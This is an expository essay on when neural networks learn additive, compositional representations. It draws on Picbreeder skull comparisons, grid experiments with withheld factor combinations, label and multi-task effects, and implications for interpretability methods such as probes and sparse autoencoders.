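The theorem lets us infer structure from reliable generalisation. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that we cannot infer it from good performance alone. Their evidence is a comparison of two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

One of them came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the site produced variations by mutating the favourites' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical, and later face-like, long before they looked like a skull.

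To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the Picbreeder network as an equivalent one with ordinary layers and replaced its weights with random ones. They then trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

Because the input is only a position, one can plot every neuron's output as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and some neurons correspond to the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' outputs form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. When the researchers varied single weights, one weight in the Picbreeder network widened the mouth and another closed an eye, whereas such changes in the trained network distorted the whole skull.

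Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job in different places, such as the two sides of the face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured kind, in both large and small models.

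The trained network's features could look disordered in single neurons but tidy in suitable mixtures of neurons. However, the network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues plotted mixtures chosen by principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

The comparison is also limited because Picbreeder visitors kept choosing networks whose mutations produced interesting pictures, so they indirectly selected for weights with meaningful effects. The trained network had no such selection. Gradient descent isn't necessarily responsible for the difference either. In a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks when its only goal was to match a given picture.

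The skulls do not contradict the theorem, because matching one output requires much less than generalising to all combinations. The training data contained every pixel, so nothing tested whether the network could apply what it had learned about one side of the face to the other. Also, Kumar and colleagues examine how neurons and weights are organised throughout a network, while additive structure is a property of the activations at one layer. If we rotate an additive code so that every neuron responds to a mixture of all factors, the neurons will look disorganised but the activations will still be additive.

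### Does the difference matter later?

Two networks can behave identically on every input but differ internally. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether such differences affect further training. They trained networks on only part of the input range, first towards a variation of the original function and then back towards the original, over many cycles. They then measured how much the output had deteriorated on the rest of the range.

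For example, one can build a network by hand that computes $y = |x|$ with a single weight setting the slope on both sides of zero. Training it on positive inputs with a slightly steeper slope also changes the slope correctly for negative inputs, even though the new data contained none. A network trained from scratch usually has no such shared weight. In experiments with this function and with Picbreeder pictures, unified networks, which share mechanisms in this way, forgot substantially less than the others. Training new networks to imitate the internals of unified ones also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the internals themselves made the difference. The advantage depends on small, compatible changes, because too large a change of slope can destroy the shared mechanism.

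Other work qualifies the claim that gradient descent produces fractured networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of Picbreeder networks and retrained the weights by gradient descent, which produced partly symmetrical internal patterns. Repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others in the same layer gave similar results, and in one case reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard pruning methods did not produce such patterns.

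Do and colleagues scored their networks by changing one weight at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. For each picture, the scores peaked at an intermediate network depth. The score is a rough measure, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with vision-language models and reports an intermediate result. Changing single weights in the resulting skull network altered the picture smoothly, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or an eye.

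Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network alongside the main one to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for activations that were easy to reconstruct. With this addition, a network trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed more regular internal patterns, while its output hardly changed.

They then trained small transformers to divide whole numbers modulo 97. This task is closer to the blue-square test because the validation data are new pairs of numbers. In a typical run without the extra network, the transformer learned the training pairs in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the new ones. With the extra network, the median number of steps to reach 99% accuracy on new pairs was about 12 times lower. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across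 models. But it concerns how compressible the activations are, not whether they are additive, and ordinary training also reached the solution, but later.

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) draws a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. Freeborn argues that fragmentation is the default, though unification is possible. On this account, networks can fit data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to unify it once predictions are good enough.

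### From behaviour to representation

Kumar and colleagues also looked for fractures in the behaviour of large language models. When they asked GPT-3 to add up pencils, pens and erasers, it was right all three times. When they asked it to add the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it was wrong every time. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. They point out that it may have a single procedure for addition, or it may have separate procedures that cover more cases.

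Vegner and colleagues explain why behaviour alone often cannot settle such questions. They borrow from linguistics the distinction between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, what a system does on a particular occasion. Behavioural systematicity concerns performance, while representational systematicity concerns competence. What a test result implies about competence depends on whether the task can be solved without it.

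Success on a task proves little if the task has a shortcut. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Some animals solved it by responding to how varied the items were, without reasoning about sameness. Similarly, researchers designed the SCAN benchmark to test composition by asking networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, but others later argued that simple modelling tricks were enough to do well on it.

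Fodor and Pylyshyn's position implies that a system can succeed at a task with no shortcut only if it has systematic representations. According to Vegner and colleagues, a system that succeeded without them would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to neural networks. Even on such a task, failure doesn't show that a system lacks systematic representations, because it may have them without using them.

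Drawing one skull has an obvious shortcut, since a network can learn each side separately. For the task of naming factor values, the theorem of Uselis and colleagues shows that structure can be inferred if readouts trained on every permitted set all give correct and equally confident answers. Ordinary use of a model can't establish this, because the test requires access to the activations and training new readouts on them. The test is therefore already partly an examination of the representation.

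### Consequences for interpretability

Researchers studying what networks compute often assume some form of the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as the claim that an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. Uselis and colleagues prove that models need such sums to generalise to new combinations, and regard this theorem as an explanation of why the hypothesis should hold.

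The theorem supports an additive code, in which the vectors for a factor's values can form a curve or fill several dimensions. Some methods assume more than this, and look for a single direction per concept, along which the activation moves as the concept becomes stronger. In a CLIP-type model, Uselis and colleagues found that the vectors for different sizes in dSprites lay almost on a straight line. Those for orientation formed a gentle curve in two dimensions, and those for an object's vertical position in MPI3D needed four dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A method that allowed only one direction would describe size well but miss part of the variation in orientation and vertical position.

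*Sparse autoencoders* learn a large dictionary of vectors and reconstruct each activation from as few of them as possible. Suppose a perfectly additive network represents nine colours and nine shapes. A dictionary with 18 entries, one per colour and one per shape, needs two entries to reconstruct a blue square. A dictionary with 81 entries, one per combination, needs only one. If the autoencoder only minimises the number of active entries and has room for all 81, it will learn a separate feature for every combination, even though the network builds the combinations from reusable parts. But if an activation contains three colours and three shapes in every pairing, the 81-entry dictionary needs nine entries and the 18-entry dictionary needs six, so minimising active entries favours separate features for colour and shape. The features a sparse autoencoder finds therefore depend on how often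 things occur together as well as on the network's structure.

A direction may also exist without affecting the network's output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a feature is linearly decodable from the claim that the network uses it to produce its output, and argues that each claim can be tested only for a specific feature. A probe can support the first claim, but the second requires an intervention, such as replacing the "red" part of an activation with the "blue" part and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

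Such edits work best when the code is additive, because the step from red to blue is then the same for every shape. In the partly additive models that Uselis and colleagues measured, a step computed from circles would be only roughly right for squares. Researchers can check how well a step transfers by computing it from some shapes and testing it on others.

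## Which data and labels make a network learn additive structure

How additive a network's activations become depends on how many combinations of factor values its training data contains, and on whether the labels of different combinations have anything in common. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues studied the effect of the data by training networks from scratch on images and controlling which combinations appeared.

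### A grid with missing cells

In their experiments, two factors have $n$ values each, so the $n^2$ combinations form a square grid. The training set contains $k$ combinations for each value. For three digits in three colours and $k=2$, the grid looks like this:

| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | training | training | test |
| **3** | test | training | training |
| **6** | training | test | training |

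In the training set, every digit occurs in two colours and every colour occurs with two digits. With $n$ digits, $n$ colours and $k$ colours per digit, there are $nk$ combinations for training and $n(n-k)$ for testing. Other image properties, such as position or background, vary freely and have no labels.

Each network was a ResNet-50 with one linear output layer per factor. Uselis and colleagues deliberately made the conditions favourable, for example by choosing the training epoch at which each network was most accurate on the test combinations, which nobody could do in a real application. The accuracies are therefore best cases, so failures are stronger evidence than successes.

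With $n=3$ and $k=2$, the networks classified almost 100% of images correctly when the combinations were familiar. On unseen combinations, digit accuracy fell by about 78%, to about 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits.

Accuracy below chance suggests that the network uses a shortcut. Every blue training image is a 3 or a 6, so treating blue as evidence against 0 reduces errors in training, but it counts against the correct answer for every blue 0 in the test set.

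In each image collection, at least one factor lost little accuracy, from 3% for the orientation of abstract outlines to 17% for the colour of objects in simple 3D scenes, while others lost far more. Uselis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks tend to rely on simple features. Colour is easy to read from pixels, so a network may use it to predict the digit but would gain little from using the digit to predict colour.

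### More combinations or more images

Networks classified unseen combinations more accurately when the grid was larger, with only one combination withheld per value and the number of images held constant. Accuracy also improved when training included more combinations from a grid of fixed size. For example, networks trained on 60,000 images of ten digits in ten colours classified 66.0% of unseen combinations correctly with $k=4$ and 95.1% with $k=8$.

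Both changes weaken the shortcut. Knowing the colour narrows the digit from $n$ possibilities to $k$, which gives $\log_2(n/k)$ bits of information. This is 0.58 bits for two colours out of three, but only 0.15 bits for nine out of ten.

The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy also tended to rise with $n$ when $k$ stayed the same, even though each colour then reveals more about the digit. This may be because a network relying on colour needs a separate rule for each colour, such as "if blue, decide between 3 and 6". With ten colours it would need ten rules, and a single digit recogniser that works for every colour may be easier to learn.

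Adding more images of the same combinations helped much less. Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the training sets, up to 30,000 images for two datasets and 120,000 for two others, but accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

This comparison is less informative than it seems, because it used $n=3$ and $k=1$. If every 0 is red, every 3 green and every 6 blue, the digit and colour labels always agree. An output layer meant for digits could then read only the colour and make no training errors, however many such images were added. A repetition with photographs of real objects and $k=2$ gives better evidence, because its labels distinguish the two factors. There too, more images of the same combinations did not help, but more values and more combinations did.

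### Decodable first, additive later

To find out what changed inside the networks, Uselis and colleagues measured how decodable and how additive the activations were across the whole grid. They describe three phases as the share of combinations in training grows:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of probes trained on all combinations | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Additive structure |
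|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | below 80% | about chance | little |
| 25–75% | about 100% | 60–80% | beginning to form |
| Over 75% | about 100% | over 90% on most collections | $R^2$ above 0.8 |

Their summary starts the middle phase at 10% instead of 25%. They also give two thresholds for orthogonality in the last phase, an average cosine between factors below 0.1 in one place and below 0.2 in another. Which threshold they used matters little here, because orthogonality alone is weak evidence of additivity. The $R^2$ values are more informative because they exceed 0.8, far more than an equidistant code would reach on a large grid.

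In the middle phase, both factors are decodable, but the network misclassifies 20 to 40% of unseen combinations, much as the probes in the earlier four-class example misclassified the blue square.

The phases do not show that additivity raises accuracy, since wider coverage could improve both. $R^2$ averages over the whole grid, so it would rise with coverage even if the network arranged only its training combinations additively. Measuring $R^2$ separately for training and unseen combinations would be a better test.

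### Two combinations per value

Once activations are additive, a readout needs far less data than the network needed to become additive. In the grid above, the activation of the unseen blue 0 follows from three familiar ones:

$$h_{\text{blue 0}} = h_{\text{green 0}} - h_{\text{green 3}} + h_{\text{blue 3}}$$

Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough to determine every digit and colour vector, however many values there are. For ten digits in ten colours, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. The average activation of each training combination, minus the overall mean, is the sum of one digit vector and one colour vector. With $n$ digits and $n$ colours, the $2n$ training combinations give $2n$ equations for the $2n$ unknown vectors. One equation follows from the others, but the vectors of each factor must also average to zero, which makes the solution unique. With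 only one combination per value, each digit vector would appear only in a sum with the same colour vector, so the two could not be separated.

The proposition also assumes that the factor vectors are independent, meaning that together they span $2n-1$ dimensions, which is 19 for ten values per factor and 119 for 60. Independence makes it possible to build a linear readout that responds to only one value. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when factors have many values, and expect that a weaker one would be enough. The earlier example of sizes along a line supports this expectation, since the sizes need only one dimension.

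The result is more fragile when activations are only roughly additive. The blue 0 required three familiar activations, but on a ten-by-ten grid with $k=2$, some unseen combinations require a chain of nine. If each activation deviates from the additive pattern by a similar amount, independently of the others, the error at the end of such a chain is about three times that of a single activation.

Uselis and colleagues applied this method to four public networks: an ImageNet classifier, two DINO models and CLIP. They solved for the factor vectors using two combinations per value, then classified images of unseen combinations by projecting their activations onto those vectors. On every collection, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor, but none was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, and the larger DINO model on shape, size and orientation. On the photographs of real objects,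 all four were nearly perfect on colour and worse on shape.

They also trained ordinary probes on the same networks. The next table gives results for FSprites, a collection of abstract outlines that they made by connecting 5 to 15 points. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy of a linear probe and the second that of a probe with two hidden layers:

| Network | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
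|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO (no labels) | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| Vision transformer, DINO (no labels) | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

The two ResNets have the same architecture, but only one, the classifier, learned from one-hot labels. With linear probes, the classifier was at most four points behind the other ResNet and about level with CLIP, which suggests that one-hot labels don't destroy the structure that linear readouts need. But with the more powerful probes, it was 10 to 15 points behind. The two networks differ in their whole training procedure, so the labels may not be the only cause.

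### What the labels reward

The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch had separate labels for each factor. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Consider the unconstrained features model with squared error, which Massion and colleagues used to study label vectors. For given weights $W$ and constants $b$, the activation of a training input with label vector $y$ minimises $\lVert Wh+b-y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

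$$h = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1}W^\top (y-b)$$

The activation is therefore a linear function of the label vector plus a constant, so if the label vector is a sum of parts, the activation is a sum of corresponding parts plus the same constant.

If colour and shape have separate labels, the label vectors of red circles and red squares are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), where the first two entries give the colour and the last two give the shape. Each vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, so the activations are additive too. If each combination has its own label instead, the two label vectors have no part in common, so the labels give the activations no additive structure.

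The images and the number of examples can be the same in both cases. This fits the colour-shape experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who gave each combination its own label and saw the early similarity between related classes fade.

The formula applies only to training inputs. If blue squares are missing from training, it makes the activations of the other three classes additive, but only trivially, because any three points can be completed to a parallelogram. It does not determine where the network will place the blue square. This is why separate labels did not prevent the failures with $n=3$ and $k=2$. The labels can favour an additive arrangement of the training combinations, but the network must also learn features that extend this arrangement to the rest of the grid.

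Having more factors in the data seems to help a network learn additive structure. Uselis and colleagues extended their synthetic experiments beyond two factors in their 2026 paper, which also proves that reliable linear readouts require additive structure. With standard classification losses, additive structure and orthogonality emerged more strongly as the number of factors grew.

### Many tasks on the same inputs

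The labels do not have to name the factors. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained networks on yes-or-no questions that each depended on several factors. Their inputs came from five continuous variables, which one can think of as a berry's size, colour and other properties. A first network scrambled these variables into a code with nearly 200 dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units were active for any input. Linear classifiers trained on this code with half of the variables' range did much worse on the other half.

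A second network received this scrambled code and learned several tasks at once. Each task was to determine which side of a random flat boundary an input lay on in the five-dimensional space of variables. Johnston and Fusi then froze the network, trained a linear classifier for a new task on half the space, and tested it on the other half.

When the network was trained on a single task, its activations spread along only one direction, which was useless for most new tasks. With eight training tasks, classifiers trained for new tasks on half of the space were more than 90% accurate on the other half. With nine, a linear regression trained on half of the space could also predict the values of the variables in the other half, with an $r^2$ above 0.8, even though the network had been trained only on yes-or-no labels.

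This happens because all the answers depend on the same five variables, so the fifteen outputs, one per task, vary mainly in about five directions. Gradient descent strengthens the part of the activations that contributes to many outputs at once, which is roughly a linear copy of the variables.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, turned a version of this argument into a theorem. They considered systems that receive noisy measurements over time and report the correct probability for each answer. Such a probability reveals how far the best estimate lies from the boundary. If $d$ is that distance, $\sigma$ the noise and $t$ the number of measurements, then

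$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose there are two variables, the questions are whether each is positive, and $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ is 0.1. Probabilities of 0.84 and 0.98 then place the estimate at about (0.1, 0.2). Without noise, both probabilities would be 1 and would reveal only the signs.

The distances to the task boundaries generally determine the estimate of the variables if there are at least as many tasks as variables and the boundaries point in enough different directions. The network computes its probabilities by applying an S-shaped function to weighted sums of its activations. These sums are approximately proportional to the distances, so a linear probe can recover the variables. If the boundaries are random, the directions for different variables also become orthogonal as the number of tasks grows far beyond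 the number of variables.

The theorem assumes that the network outputs the ideal probability for every question. If its errors are independent and average zero, the resulting error in the variables shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks. Vafidis and colleagues observed the predicted structure in recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers.

These results concern a slightly easier problem than the missing cells of a grid. In their main experiment, Johnston and Fusi trained the network on the whole space and restricted only the new readout to half of it. They came closer to the harder problem with images of chairs that varied in type, position and rotation. They first passed the images through a network trained on ImageNet, whose activations did not support transfer for position and rotation. They then trained a small network on top of it to do several tasks,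 and the small network's activations did support transfer. When they withheld some types of chair from the small network's training, readouts for new categories still transferred, but readouts for exact positions and angles transferred less well.

Learning several tasks may have a similar effect in the brain. Courellis and colleagues recorded more than 3,000 neurons in 17 people with epilepsy who already had brain electrodes for medical reasons, according to *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought* from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. The participants learned by trial and error whether to press the left or right button for each of several images. The researchers then reversed all the correct answers without warning. After a few errors, participants could infer that the answers for the remaining images had changed too.

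When participants made this inference successfully, the hippocampal activity patterns for the two sets of rules lay in parallel planes, so a change of rules shifted the activity for every image in a similar way, as in an additive code. When inference failed, the geometry was disordered. The researchers did not find the parallel structure in the amygdala or the frontal cortex. It also appeared in the hippocampus of participants who learned the rules from verbal instructions.

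The images were the same before and after the structure appeared, so the structure must have come from what the participants had learned about them. But the experiment involved only two sets of rules, which is too few to test the prediction that the structure grows stronger as the number of tasks increases. It also only shows that orderly geometry and successful inference occur together.

### Changing only the labels

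The most direct way to test the effect of labels would be to train two copies of a network on the same coloured shapes, one with a label for each combination and the other with separate labels for colour and shape. Probes could then be trained on each network's activations for some of the combinations and tested on the rest. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

In 2023, Johnston and Fusi compared networks trained on the same inputs but different tasks. They divided each of the five variables into two or three ranges, which gave 32 or 243 combinations, and randomly assigned each combination to one of two categories. The correct answer depends on the whole combination of ranges, much as a combination label does. Networks trained only on these tasks did not develop a strongly abstract code, even with 15 tasks. Training on many tasks is therefore not enough to produce such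 a code if their answers have no common structure.

A network can learn many labels for whole combinations of factors and still keep a largely additive code, provided that enough of its other labels depend on the factors separately. When networks learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries and more than 45 of the random tasks, their activations still supported transfer well. The flat-boundary tasks all strengthened the same few directions, while each random task added a small component of its own.

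Splitting labels into parts seems to help only up to a point. *Reachability Is Not Generalization* (2026) compares ways of splitting the labels used to recognise actions in videos of assembly work. The usual split into a verb and a noun gave the best results on unseen combinations, and splitting the labels further made these results worse.

Training the parts jointly also worked less well than training them independently, mainly on unseen combinations. On familiar combinations, the two methods differed by less than two percentage points in either direction, so the joint model did not simply lack capacity. The paper attributes the joint model's disadvantage to reliance on verbs and objects that often occur together. Sharing a network between tasks helped Johnston and Fusi's models, whose training inputs covered the whole space. But when many combinations are missing, sharing can let a network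 use one factor to guess another, as with the blue 0.
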